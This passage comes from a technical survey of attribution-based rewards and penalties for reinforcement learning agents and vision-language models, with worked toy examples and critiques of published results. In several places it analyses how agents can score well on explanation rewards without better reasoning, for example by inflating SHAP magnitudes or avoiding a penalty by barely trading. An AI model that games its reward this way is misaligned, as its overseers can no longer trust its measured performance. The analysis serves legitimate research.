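As with the task reward, the difference between the weights stays at 0.8 as long as the two inputs are identical. A positive reward would raise both weights and move the ball's share towards one half, but never past it. In this state, rewarding the lucky move leaves the ball with a larger share than penalizing the move would.

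Averaged over the agent's possible moves, the additive attribution reward has no effect on the weight update. The overlap score is the same for up and down in this policy, so the rule subtracts 1.5 from both rewards, which gives −0.5 for up and −2.5 for down. The average change in each weight is the step size times p(1 − p) times the gap between the two rewards, or 0.1 × 0.178 × 2 = 0.036. The task rewards alone, 1 and −1, have the same gap and so produce the same change. The gated rule leaves the reward for down, the wrong move, at −1, so the gap shrinks to 0.5 and the average change to 0.009. The agent then learns a quarter as fast, and the difference between its weights still doesn't change.

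### The missing term

Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, derive the gradient for programs that mix random sampling with ordinary computation. If the reward R depends on the action a and also directly on the weights θ, the gradient of the expected reward is

E[ R(a, θ) · ∇ log π(a | s) + ∇R(a, θ) ]

The first term accounts for how the weights affect which action the agent samples, and the second for how they directly affect the reward. With an ordinary task reward the second term is zero. In Pong, for example, the weights affect the score only through the agent's moves. Standard reinforcement learning programs therefore leave the second term out and treat each reward as a constant. But an attribution reward depends directly on the weights, and the omitted term is the one that contains the derivative of the attribution. *Steering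 the Fidelity in State Preparation on Noisy Bosonic Systems* (2026), a paper on preparing quantum states, keeps both terms for an objective that depends on its parameters in both ways.

In the example, the ball's share is w₁/(w₁ + w₂). Its derivative is 0.694 with respect to the ball's weight and −0.139 with respect to the opponent's. Multiplying these derivatives by L and the step size shows that the missing term adds 0.208 to the ball's weight and subtracts 0.042 from the opponent's.

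A designer who can compute such a derivative can also add a penalty directly to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. A penalty of 0.5w₂² has the derivative w₂, so one step lowers the opponent's weight by 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.1.

| After one step | Ball's weight | Opponent's weight | Ball's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.200 | 1.000 | 0.167 |
| Reward of −0.5, treated as a constant | 0.188 | 0.988 | 0.160 |
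| The same reward with the missing term | 0.397 | 0.947 | 0.295 |
| Penalty of 0.5w₂² | 0.200 | 0.900 | 0.182 |

The penalty also lowers the agent's probability of choosing the correct move to 0.750. The task reward raises this probability again by increasing both weights equally, and the penalty then undoes the increase in the opponent's weight. Over many steps, the opponent's weight shrinks towards zero while the ball's weight grows.

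### When a reward can change the reasons

The difference between the weights can change once the agent meets states in which the inputs differ. Suppose the ball is up (1) and the opponent is down (−1). The agent then moves up with a probability of only 0.31. When it does, a reward of 1 adds 0.069 to the ball's weight and subtracts 0.069 from the opponent's, so the task reward alone corrects the agent in such a state.

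An attribution reward can change what the agent learns when only one of the inputs is visible. Suppose each attribution is the gradient times the input, and the gated rule has L = 3 and T = 2/3. If the ball flickers out of a frame, its input is 0 and the opponent receives all the attribution. The correct move then earns 1 + 3(0 − 0.667) = −1, the same as an error, so the average update is zero. With the task reward alone, the opponent's weight would have grown. If the ball is visible and the opponent is hidden, the correct move earns 2, the gap to an error widens from 2 to 3, and the ball's weight grows 1.5 times as fast. The gated reward therefore gives some states more influence on learning than others. The additive rule would have no average effect here, because the gap stays at 2.

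In longer episodes, a high overlap score also reinforces the earlier moves that led to it. The agent may then learn to seek out situations where its score is high, perhaps without changing how it decides.

Rewards are more useful when the agent can respond to the same input in ways that rely on different things. The main example is a language model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Suppose it is equally likely to answer a question with an argument based on the relevant evidence or one based on an irrelevant cue, and both lead to the right answer. If each earns a task reward of 1, training doesn't change their probabilities on average. If adding an attribution term changes the rewards to 1.3 and −0.5, the argument based on the evidence becomes more likely, because the model sampled the argument as well as the answer. This only works if the model already writes that argument sometimes,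 and it only matters if the written argument affects the answer.

A designer could create the same kind of variation in a game by making the agent choose a region of the screen to look at before it moves. Looking at a region would then be an action with its own probability, which a reward could change. Schulman and colleagues mention attention as one of the operations their method can handle in this way.

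### The "right for the right reasons" loss

The best-known penalty comes from image and text classification. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, train a classifier to minimise

−Σ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σ ( Mₙd · ∂/∂xₙd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ )² + λ₂ Σ θᵢ²

The first term is the usual loss for wrong answers, where yₙₖ is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability. The mask Mₙd is 1 if feature d should be irrelevant to example n and 0 otherwise. The second term therefore grows when the output is sensitive to a feature that should be irrelevant, and the third keeps the weights small. The update requires the gradient of a gradient, which standard software can compute.

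The mask marks irrelevant features because Ross and colleagues couldn't say how large the gradients of relevant ones should be. A confident classifier may have small gradients everywhere, and forcing some of them to be larger would be wrong.

Their simplest experiment resembles Pong. Each image had 5 by 5 coloured pixels. Images in the first class obeyed two rules: the four corners had the same colour, and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. Images in the second class broke both rules. Either rule was enough to classify every image, but the network learned the corner rule every time. When the researchers penalised gradients in the corners, it switched to the other rule. This took about 1,000 marked images, or 50 if every training batch included marked ones.

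Another experiment used misleading features that change between training and test. In Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, each training image has a grey patch in a random corner, and the patch's shade depends on the digit. In the test images the shade is random. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% in the test. With a penalty for relying on the patches, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the network reaches on digits without patches.

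Another dataset combined 4 measurements of iris flowers with 30 measurements from breast cancer patients, so that either group could predict the label. Average test accuracy was 92% but fell to 81% when the researchers removed the flower measurements from the test data. A network trained with a penalty on those measurements did almost equally well with and without them.

Ordinary validation data can't show how strong the penalty should be, because they contain the same misleading correlation. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are roughly equal, which in most of their experiments meant a value of 1,000. A value ten times too large or too small made little difference, but a much larger one reduced the network to guessing. The toy policy suggests why. With two actions, the quantity inside the square is (1 − 2p)w₂, so the penalty falls if the agent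 stops using the opponent or if p moves to one half, where the agent has no preference between the actions.

If nobody knows which features are wrong, Ross and colleagues train a network, mark the features with its largest gradients as forbidden, and train a second network to predict without relying on them. They can repeat this to produce more networks. On Decoy MNIST, the second network already had normal accuracy. An expert still has to choose among the networks, and in some runs the last one went back to using the decoy patches.

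A mask also can't correct a relevant feature that the network uses in the wrong direction. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) describes a model that learned to predict a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma, because hospitals had usually sent them directly to intensive care and the treatment worked. A doctor would mark asthma as relevant, so this model could pass both a mask and an overlap score. Ross and colleagues suggest, as future work, specifying the expected sign of a feature's effect.

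### Saliency-guided Q-networks

Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, bring attributions into the loss of an agent. Their program computes an importance map for the Q-value with guided backpropagation and keeps only the pixels with the highest attributions, which gives a mask m of zeros and ones. It then adds a consistency loss to the agent's usual loss:

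( Q(s, a) − Q(m·s, a) )²

The loss is small if blacking out everything outside the mask leaves the Q-value unchanged. It changes the network through the Q-values with and without the blackout, so training doesn't require differentiating the attribution itself. A second loss trains the network to predict the mask from the image blended with a random photograph, which encourages internal features that ignore the background.

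The researchers trained agents on five simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk, for 500,000 steps with a fixed background. They then tested the agents with videos behind the figure, and in a harder version also replaced the ground and the shadows. SAC is the standard algorithm they added the two losses to. The numbers are average returns over the five tasks.

| Version | Training scene | Video background | Ground and shadows also replaced |
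|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 543 | 321 | 126 |
| With the consistency loss | 781 | 647 | 362 |
| With mask prediction | 940 | 789 | 375 |
| With both | 938 | 906 | 747 |

In the hardest test, each loss alone adds about 240 points and the two together add 621. The strongest rival method, which also used the blended photographs, averaged 468 in that test, so the photographs alone don't explain the advantage.

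This method would not have helped the Pong agent. The mask comes from the agent's own attributions, so it would keep the opponent's paddle, and the consistency loss would not discourage the agent from relying on it. Bertoin and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the first attribution maps are reasonably good. It strengthens the agent's reliance on the features it already uses, which helps against moving backgrounds but could also reinforce reliance on a spurious object.

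### Human explanations as feedback

The mask can come from a person instead. *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020) presents EXPAND, in which a trainer watches recordings of the agent, labels actions as good or bad, and marks the objects that matter with boxes. Object-tracking software draws most of the boxes. The program then makes several copies of each image, blurring everything outside the boxes to a different degree in each. One loss makes the Q-values agree with the trainer's labels on both the original and the blurred images, and another penalises any change in the Q-values between an original and its blurred copies.

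In the toy policy, replacing the opponent's height of 1 with 0 changes the weighted sum by w₂. Squaring this change gives the penalty from the worked example, apart from the factor of 0.5. Penalising the change in output when an input is replaced can therefore have the same effect as penalising the attribution, and it doesn't require computing an attribution.

Guan and colleagues tested EXPAND on a taxi game and four Atari games, using a trained agent and hand-written rules in place of a human trainer. In Pong and the taxi game, EXPAND learned to play almost perfectly with 35% less experience. On the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, it only matched a version that learned from the good and bad labels alone. In a small study with people, trainers had up to 30 minutes to teach an agent to overtake cars. They gave an average of 2,026 labels when they added boxes and 2,405 when they didn't,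 so the boxes took little time, and the agents learned faster with them.

In the same experiments, a comparison method called Attention-Align penalised the squared difference between the agent's importance map and the marked boxes, as a classifier's loss might. It failed to learn a usable policy in any of the five games. Guan and colleagues suspect that matching the map conflicted with earning reward, and that reinforcement learning is too unstable for this kind of loss. A penalty that works in the toy policy or on handwritten digits may therefore stop an agent from learning its task.

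EXPAND reports scores and learning speed in the normal games, but no intervention test. In Pong, the boxes covered both paddles and the ball, so the faulty agent would have satisfied them.

### Classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Researchers working on classifiers have more recently tried to avoid marking images by hand. In *Learning to Look*, Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi (2025) prompt a vision-language model to find the "digit" in each image and train the classifier to match the resulting map. This gave 96.2% accuracy on Decoy MNIST. The older loss by Ross and colleagues, which used masks made by people, reached 99.0% in the same comparison.

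Colored MNIST is harder because the colour that identifies the digit is on the digit itself. Each digit has its own colour in training, and the test reverses the colours, so a network that relies on colour gets almost everything wrong. An ordinary network and one trained with the older loss both scored 0.1%. A mask that forbids certain pixels can't forbid their colour while allowing their shape. Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi reached 64.9% by reducing the map to a thin band around the digit's outline, but to do this they needed to know that the network should use shape rather than colour.

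Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, use object outlines that already come with many image collections. Their importance maps come from Grad-CAM, which combines a network's internal feature maps according to their gradients. The loss adds

λ(β − α)

where α is the map's average value inside the outline and β is its average outside, so the network has to look at the object as well as ignore the surroundings. Across six kinds of network and three data sets, the overlap between map and outline rose from between 2% and 14% to between 34% and 81%. Overlap here means the area the two share divided by the area they cover together.

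Accuracy improved in 16 of the 18 combinations, with changes ranging from a loss of 2.6 percentage points to a gain of 12. A version with much cruder outlines, taken from an image-and-text model, had overlaps of only 2% to 13% but was just as accurate, and Hundal and colleagues' version was more accurate than it in exactly half the combinations. So most of the improvement in the maps did not make the answers more accurate. These were ordinary test sets, in which background correlations from training presumably still held, so accuracy was a poor test of the network's reasons.

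Hundal and colleagues also trained game-playing agents on four tasks in a first-person shooter. The overlap rose significantly, but the increase in average return was not statistically significant. The maps explained the critic's estimate of future reward, since an agent has no correct label to explain. The penalty may therefore have changed which parts of the input affected that estimate without much changing how the agent chose its actions.

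The method needs only one extra backward pass per batch, because the program can sum the outputs for all images in the batch and still recover a separate gradient for each image. Training took 0.2% to 73% longer, depending on the network and data set, and using the trained network takes no extra computation.

### Removing or varying the feature

If a feature is never useful and the program can delete it, as with the opponent in the repaired Pong agent, deleting it is simpler and more certain to work than any penalty.

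Deletion is harder with images. Guan and colleagues compared EXPAND with a method that trains a separate network to predict where a person would look and hides the rest of the screen from the agent. This method helped in Pong but did harm in the games with more complicated screens. The predictions can fail in situations the trainer never saw, and the agent then can't see what they hide. Ross and colleagues similarly prefer a penalty because masks may be imprecise, and a model can still use a penalised feature if the task strongly requires it. Their mask can also forbid a feature in one example and allow it in another, which deletion can't do.

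The alternative is to keep the feature and break the correlation during training. Suppose the opponent is in the opposite position to the ball in 2% of the toy policy's decisions, and the agent receives only the task reward of 1 or −1. The other 98% of decisions change both weights equally, so the difference between them stays the same. In the conflicting 2%, the average update raises the ball's weight and lowers the opponent's by the same amount, initially 0.043. The two weights are equal after about 420 decisions, and after that the ball's weight is larger. Rare exceptions can be enough because no other updates reverse this change in the difference.

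This may be why placing the coin randomly in just 2% of CoinRun training levels made agents ignore it much less often. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with different shares of such levels, and the agents ignored the coin less often as the share rose.

Varying an agent's training input protects it only against the correlations that the variation breaks. *Network Randomization* (2019) randomly alters the look of an agent's visual input so that it learns to play CoinRun in unfamiliar surroundings. But the coin in CoinRun always lies at the far right, so an agent that just runs right would still pass the test. The paper also notes that the randomization can reduce performance in training. Guan and colleagues found that cropping or blurring images without regard to which parts matter didn't help their agents and made them worse in some games.

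If the designer can vary the feature, doing so is the better choice, because the task reward alone then favours the right reasons. It also provides the intervention test that one would want at the end anyway. A penalty is more useful when nobody can produce new examples, as with existing hospital records.

### When a reward is still the better choice

A loss penalty can only use a score that has a useful derivative. Gradient attributions have one, and so in principle do blurring and sampled Shapley values, although differentiating through hundreds of altered inputs takes a lot of computation. A person's rating of an explanation has no derivative, nor does the result of moving the opponent's paddle in a running game, and a score that jumps at a threshold has no useful one. The first term of Schulman and colleagues' formula needs only the value of the reward, so it can work with all of these.

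A reward can also be used when the designer can't see inside the model. For example, a company might keep its model's weights secret but let customers train the model by submitting a score for each output. A customer could change parts of the input, observe how the output changes, and include the result in the score. The customer couldn't add a penalty on the model's gradients.

In both situations, the reward still needs samples that differ in what they rely on. If the agent's actions don't provide this variation, the designer can vary the network's weights. Evolutionary methods try several slightly different copies of a network and move towards those that earn the most reward. In the toy policy, a copy with an opponent weight of 0.9 has a ball share of 0.182, and one with a weight of 1.1 has 0.154. With L = 3, the first copy earns 0.084 more for its reasons but 0.071 less on the task, because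 it gives the correct move a lower probability. Its total is 0.013 higher, so an evolutionary method can shrink the difference between the weights even though the two inputs are identical.

This restores the influence that an ordinary policy-gradient update leaves out, but Schulman and colleagues point out that estimates of this kind become noisier as the number of sampled variables grows, often in proportion to it. The toy policy has two weights, while a network that plays Atari games may have millions.

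## Results with control agents

A base station, the mast that connects nearby phones to a mobile network, divides a fixed amount of radio capacity among services with different needs. Rezazadeh and colleagues trained agents to do this, and added a reward computed from SHAP's approximate Shapley values to the task reward. This follows the additive rule, except that nobody specifies which inputs count as right reasons.

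### Dividing a base station's capacity

The simulated base station has 100 blocks of capacity. Three services share them, each with a limit on how long its data should wait: urgent messages (10 ms), mobile broadband (40 ms), and large numbers of small connected devices (20 ms). Each service has its own agent, a network with two layers of 24 neurons that estimates Q-values. The agent requests blocks in steps of ten, based on the average signal quality of its users, its traffic volume, and the capacity that the other agents have left. The task reward depends on the gap between what the agent allocated and what the service needed. Within the acceptable range, the reward peaks at 0.25.

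To compute the added reward, the program draws a batch of 32 past decisions from a memory of up to 20,000. It calculates the SHAP value φ of each input for each decision, and turns the absolute values into proportions with a softmax:

pᵢ = exp|φᵢ| / Σⱼ exp|φⱼ|

It then computes the entropy of each decision, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is high when the inputs have similar SHAP values and low when one input dominates. Finally, it finds the largest entropy in the batch and adds

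μ / max H

to the agent's next reward. The weight μ sets the size of this bonus, but the paper doesn't give its value. The baseline is the same kind of agent trained on the task reward alone.

*SliceOps* (Rezazadeh, Chergui and colleagues, 2023) proposes running such agents from a separate part of the network that monitors, retrains and updates them. It uses the same reward and stated simulation settings, so the two papers come close to repeating the same experiment.

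| Paper and agent | Median delay, urgent messages | Highest share of dropped traffic, small devices (without outliers) |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper, task reward only | 3.5 ms | 7.9% |
| Original paper, with the SHAP bonus | 1.9 ms | 5.2% |
| SliceOps, task reward only | 3.75 ms | 11.7% |
| SliceOps, with the SHAP bonus | 1.5 ms | 4.8% |

The agents with the bonus did better both times, although a median training episode took 16 seconds instead of 6. But the baseline's dropped traffic differs by 3.8 percentage points between the papers, more than the 2.7 points the bonus seemed to gain in the original. Neither paper reports how many times the researchers repeated the training, so readers can't tell how much of the difference is chance. The delays in the original paper also come from the training period, so an agent that stops experimenting sooner will have a lower median delay even if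 both agents end up equally good.

### What the bonus rewards

The entropy measures how evenly influence on the chosen action is spread across the inputs. Rezazadeh and colleagues describe it as the uncertainty of that action, but an agent can be certain of an action because three inputs all support it, and the entropy will then be high.

| Absolute SHAP values of the three inputs | Entropy | Bonus with μ = 1 |
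|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.975 | 1.03 |
| 2, 2, 0 | 0.885 | 1.13 |
| 4, 0, 0 | 0.177 | 5.64 |
| 10, 0, 0 | 0.001 | about 1,000 |

The order of the inputs makes no difference. An agent with a SHAP value of 1 for one feature and 0 for all the others gets 1.03, whether that feature is causal or spurious.

The bonus can be larger for an agent that acts for worse reasons. The number of blocks a service needs depends on both its traffic and its signal quality, because a block carries less data when the signal is poor. An agent that uses both inputs equally, with SHAP values of 2 and 2, gets a bonus of 1.13, while an agent that uses only traffic, with a value of 4, gets 5.64.

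The bonus also depends on the size of the SHAP values. Multiplying them all by ten leaves each input's share of the attribution unchanged but raises the bonus from 1.03 to about 1,000. An agent could therefore score higher by making its output vary more, without changing which inputs it relies on. The papers do report values this large, including 4.32 and 10.34 for individual inputs. Taking the largest entropy in the batch limits the effect, since one evenly balanced decision keeps the bonus low for all 32 decisions in the batch.

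As evidence that the agent learned to act for sensible reasons, both papers show one decision from early in training and one from episode 500. In the original paper, poor signal quality was the main influence on the early decision, with a SHAP value of −4.32, and the agent allocated 7.004 blocks. In the later decision, traffic had a SHAP value of 3.5 and the agent allocated 14.269 blocks. SliceOps shows the same shift from signal quality to traffic. Neither paper shows such decisions for the baseline, which may have shifted in the same way. The allocations are puzzling because the agents can only choose multiples of ten. SHAP must have explained some other quantity, perhaps an average over actions, which neither paper identifies. In SliceOps, Rezazadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the SHAP values and input rankings fluctuate with the size of the background sample, though less with larger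 samples.

### Whether the bonus can change a choice

Suppose the agent is choosing either 20 or 30 blocks. The program has already computed the next bonus from a batch of earlier decisions, so the agent receives the same bonus whichever number it picks. If choosing 30 would earn 0.1 more task reward than choosing 20, it would also earn 0.1 more in total.

The choice can affect later bonuses only very indirectly. Once the memory is full, a stored decision has a 0.16% chance of appearing in any batch, and it affects the bonus directly only if it has the highest entropy of the 32 decisions in that batch. The learning algorithm also treats the bonus as a constant, as it does every other attribution reward.

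A bonus that stayed at a constant value c would still affect learning. The agents discount future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, so over a long run the bonus adds 100c to every Q-value. This is the same as potential-based shaping with a potential of −100c in every state, which, by Wiewiora's result, is equivalent to starting with Q-values that are 100c lower. The equivalence is exact for an agent that stores its Q-values in a table and approximate for a network. Low starting values make the actions an agent has tried look better than those it hasn't, so it may settle on a policy sooner. A constant bonus could therefore make learning faster and smoother without changing the agent's reasons.

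In practice the bonus drifts during training, and the memory may contain rewards from different times. If μ is 1 and the bonus rises from 1 to 2, an allocation the agent chose recently looks better by 1 than an equally good one it last tried long ago, a difference of four times the peak task reward of 0.25. The bonus then reinforces the agent's current behavior, which helps if that behavior is good.

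It's also unclear whether the bonus affects the agent's learning. The published pseudocode adds the bonus to the reward the agent observes, but the data the agent stores and learns from include the task reward without the bonus. This may just be loose notation. If the pseudocode is literally correct, the bonus had no effect on learning and the better results have some other cause.

Training a third agent with the sequence of bonuses recorded in another agent's run could resolve much of this uncertainty. The bonuses would have the right size but no connection to its own SHAP values. If the third agent performed as well as the agent that received its own bonuses, the explanations would not be responsible for the gain. Neither paper reports such a comparison.

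### Attention in both the reward and the loss

Fatehi, Rahmani Ghourtani and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Attention-Based Multi-Agent PPO for Latency Spike Resolution in 6G RAN Slicing*, use attention weights instead of SHAP values for the same kind of task. Their explanation score is

0.3 × focus + 0.3 × consistency + 0.4 × faithfulness

Focus is high when the attention weights have low entropy, so an agent again scores higher when its attention is concentrated on a few inputs. Consistency measures whether the agent's attention is similar in similar states. Faithfulness is the correlation between the attention weights and the size of the gradient of the network's performance with respect to each input.

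Unlike the SHAP bonus, faithfulness depends on which inputs the agent attends to. But it favours inputs that affect performance, and some of these, like the opponent's paddle in Pong, may not affect which action is best.

The score enters both the reward and the loss. The agent computes its attention from the state before it picks an action, so every action in that state gets the same explanation reward. The loss term can change the attention directly, so it probably has more effect than the reward.

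In the paper's main example, the delay for urgent messages suddenly rose to 1.15 ms, above the 1 ms target. The agents raised that service's share of radio blocks from 30% to 55% and cut broadband's from 50% to 30%. This brought the delay for urgent messages down to 0.98 ms, while broadband's rose from 12 to 18 ms, still within its 30 ms target. The paper also claims a 93% reduction in troubleshooting time, from an average of 11.5 minutes for a manual investigation to 0.8 minutes, but this comparison doesn't measure the effect of the explanation score.

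Fatehi and colleagues also report 94.2% for performance and 89% for explainability, compared with 93% and 15% for MAPPO, a standard method for training several agents together. But their system also adds six attention modules and a three-stage way of allocating capacity. They don't report a version that leaves out only the explanation score, so the score's contribution is unknown.

### A share trader penalised for ignoring the news

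Wendimu's master's thesis at Addis Ababa University, *Optimizing Explainable Deep Q-Learning via SHAP, LIME, & Policy Visualization* (2025), describes "explanation-aligned reward shaping", but its reward formulas contain no attributions. Wendimu applies SHAP and LIME only after training. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one decision.

One agent trades Apple shares. Its inputs are its cash, the number of shares it holds, three daily prices and a score for how positive the news is. Its reward is

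net worth − starting balance − 1,000 × conflict

where "conflict" is 1 if the agent buys when the news score is below −0.2 or sells when it is above 0.2, and 0 otherwise. This rule can make the agent prefer one action to another, which the SHAP bonus can't do directly. But it only compares the action with the news. An agent that never reads the news score can avoid the penalty by hardly ever trading, and both agents in the experiment did hardly ever trade. Out of 2,199 decisions, the agent with the penalty bought or sold 11 times and the one without it 12 times.

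The thesis gives two conflicting returns for the agent with the penalty, 154.32% in the abstract and 4.44% in a table in the results chapter. The same table gives a return of 9.82% for the baseline. The table's final balances, about $10,444 for the agent with the penalty and $10,982 for the baseline, fit these lower returns if both agents started with $10,000. By these figures, the agent with the penalty made less than half as much profit as the baseline, but it had a better Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, at 0.48 compared with 0.08.

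SHAP ranked the news score as the most influential input on average for the agent with the penalty. This would be expected if the penalty made the agent use the news, but the thesis has no matching ranking for the baseline. LIME attributed one purchase mostly to the share prices and only a little to the news.

Wendimu also trained agents on two standard control tasks. In Acrobot, where the agent swings a two-part pendulum upwards, the average score improved from −96.2 to −84.1 with a penalty for pushing against the direction of motion. In CartPole, the "explainable" agent averaged 192.4 over the last 50 episodes and the baseline 145.3. The methods chapter describes the ordinary CartPole reward, but a figure caption mentions "explainability-aware rewards". If both agents had the same reward, the 47-point gap only shows how much training runs vary. One table lists the two agents as converging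 after 55 and 130 episodes and another after about 400 and 600, although training lasted only 200.

### When people read the attributions and change the reward

Engineers can also use attributions to find faults in the reward itself. In *BEERL*, Terra, Inam and Fersman (2022) divided an agent's reward into components and calculated how much each input contributed to each one. They tried this on an agent that tilts mobile phone antennas, on CartPole and on a simulated lunar lander. They used the attributions to find biases in the reward components, and addressed these by changing the components' weights.

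In CartPole, the agent gets one reward for keeping the cart near the centre (weight 0.2) and another for keeping the pole upright (weight 0.8). The designer also grades how relevant each input should be to each reward, from 0 to 1. The program combines these grades with the attributions into a "focus value", which resembles an overlap score. The trained agent scored 0.91, but the designer gave no input a grade below 0.5. If the focus value is the average grade weighted by attribution, an agent that relied equally on all four inputs would already score 0.85.

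The focus value, which isn't part of the reward, helps a person judge whether the attributions look right and decide what to change. Reweighting can correct an agent that relies too much on the cart's position. But if a spurious feature predicts both components equally well, changing their weights gives the agent no incentive to stop using it.

*eXplainable Artificial Intelligence for RL-based Networking Solutions* (Murcia, Caicedo and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar procedure, called eXplaNet, to improve an agent that routes internet traffic. The researchers simulated a European research network with 23 nodes and 37 links. The agent minimises a cost function with three equally weighted parts, based on available bandwidth, delay and lost data. They trained a second model to predict the agent's Q-values from these quantities, and it explained 91% of the variation. SHAP and two related methods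 ranked bandwidth as most important, then delay, then lost data.

They then tried different weights and kept two versions. The first has weights of 0.6 for bandwidth, 0.3 for delay and 0.1 for lost data, and the second has 0.65, 0.35 and 0. In heavy traffic, the two versions reduced the average delay by up to 19% and 13% respectively. In light traffic, the original agent's delay was up to about 19% lower than theirs. Although the second version gives no weight to lost data, it lost less data than the original under 9 of the 16 traffic patterns, while the first did so under only 3.

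The agent's state is just its current position in the network, and bandwidth, delay and lost data affect the agent only through the cost. SHAP therefore showed which parts of the cost most influenced the Q-values, not which inputs the agent relied on. Murcia and colleagues gave the most influential parts more weight, though there's no general reason why an influential part should become more influential. They found weights that worked well in heavy traffic, but they don't report whether the same number of trials without SHAP would have found them too.

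### Copying or avoiding a teacher's reasons

Lagiokapa, Loupas and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Gaming Strategy through Explainability in Tetris*, compare a new agent's attributions with those of an agent that has already learned the game. LIME produces a list of attributions for each agent, and D is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. To make the new agent copy the teacher's reasons, they add λD to its loss. To make it find different reasons, they add

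λ / (D + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The explanations therefore enter the loss and not the reward. Like other loss penalties, they need a derivative, so the program has to differentiate through LIME's calculation.

The second term doesn't always favour a real change of reasons. Suppose the teacher's attributions are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a new agent's are 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2, it relies on the inputs in the same proportions, but D is 0.46 and the penalty is about 2.2λ. An agent that swaps the teacher's first two attributions, giving 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, has a D of only 0.18 and a penalty of about 5.6λ. Converting the attributions to shares before comparing them would correct this.

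Neither term depends on whether the teacher's reasons are good. If the teacher in Pong watches the opponent's paddle, the first term trains the new agent to watch it too, while the second might produce an agent that watches the ball, or one that watches something as irrelevant as the paddle. As with Ross and colleagues' series of classifiers, an expert would still have to judge the result. Lagiokapa and colleagues report that agents in early trials used strategies the teacher didn't and played no worse, but that the full experiments are still under way.

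### Breaking the correlation

None of the results above come from a test that broke a correlation the agent could have relied on. Fatehi and colleagues report a transfer score of 87%, compared with 75% for MAPPO, but a general transfer score doesn't isolate the effect of one misleading input. The light-traffic results for eXplaNet show that an advantage can reverse when conditions change, though the choice of weights caused that reversal.

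Some of the tasks had no obvious misleading input. All four numbers in ordinary CartPole describe the cart and the pole, so a better score is no evidence that the agent acts for better reasons. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues' version, which adds eight misleading numbers, would have been a much harder test.

At the base station, researchers could add the number of connected phones as a fourth input and make it rise and fall with traffic during training. In the test, they could hold the number of phones constant while each phone used more data. An agent that relied only on the phone count could receive a large SHAP bonus throughout training and then allocate too little capacity in the test.

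One of the 2026 agents' attention modules picked out a daily pattern of congestion at around 14:20. Moving the congestion to another time of day would show whether the agents respond to the congestion or to the clock. Shuffling the share trader's news scores between days, while leaving the prices unchanged, would show whether the penalty had made it use the news.

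## Results with vision-language and language models

A *vision-language model* takes an image and some text, such as a photograph and a question about it, and writes a reply. Like the Pong agent, it can be right for the wrong reasons. When asked the colour of a banana in a photograph, the model may write "yellow" because most bananas are yellow, regardless of what the photograph shows. It suits an attribution reward better than the toy Pong policy because it can reach the same answer through different written reasoning.

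### Comparing several answers to one question

The usual algorithm for training these models with rewards is *group-relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, often eight, and each answer i gets a reward rᵢ. The answer's advantage is

advantageᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where r̄ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. As in other policy-gradient methods, a positive advantage makes an answer more likely. The group average does the job of the baseline b, so GRPO doesn't need a critic. The algorithm also limits how far a single update can change an answer's probability, and it penalises the model for drifting far from its starting point.

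Suppose a model writes four correct answers about a photograph. Two draw mostly on the relevant object and have an overlap score of 0.4, and two draw mostly on the background and have a score of 0.2. The task reward alone is the same for all four answers, so the model learns nothing from the group. Adding the overlap score to the reward gives the first two answers an advantage of 1 and the other two an advantage of −1.

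When all the answers in a group are equally right or equally wrong, dividing by σ gives a tiny difference in attribution the same effect as a large one, even if the difference is only measurement error. If the scores were 0.31 and 0.29, the advantages would still be 1 and −1. The weight L also no longer matters, because multiplying the attribution reward by 10 or by 0.1 would leave the advantages unchanged.

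### Tracing the image through the reasoning

*Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for relying on the part of an image that a person has marked as relevant. It splits the transformer's output by token, so that each image patch's contribution to a word's score depends partly on its attention weight, and sets negative contributions to zero.

This would only show what the answer takes directly from the image. Gong and colleagues also want the information to pass through the written reasoning, so they replace the direct attention weight with a traced one:

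traced weight of patch p = Σₜ (weight from reasoning token t to patch p) × (weight from the answer to token t)

For example, suppose the reasoning contains the tokens "camera" and "the", which attend to a patch with weights of 0.3 and 0.1. If an answer token attends to "camera" with a weight of 0.5 and to "the" with a weight of 0.2, the patch has a traced weight of 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.17. The program does this for every layer and attention component, computes the contributions, and adds up the maps for all the answer tokens. Answer tokens that draw little on the reasoning, such as prepositions, therefore have little influence on the final map.

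Gong and colleagues call this tracing step heuristic, and it doesn't quite follow the route that information takes. Information that a reasoning token receives in layer 10 becomes available to other tokens only in layer 11. Multiplying two weights from layer 10 therefore combines two transfers that happen at the same time rather than one after the other. The method also ignores indirect contributions, which Gong and colleagues consider minor. However, it takes little enough compute to use on every answer during training.

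The reward is

R = accuracy + format + share of the saliency inside the box

Accuracy is 1 if another language model judges the answer correct and 0 otherwise. Format is 1 if the model puts its reasoning and answer in the required places. The share is the overlap score.

### What Saliency-R1 gained

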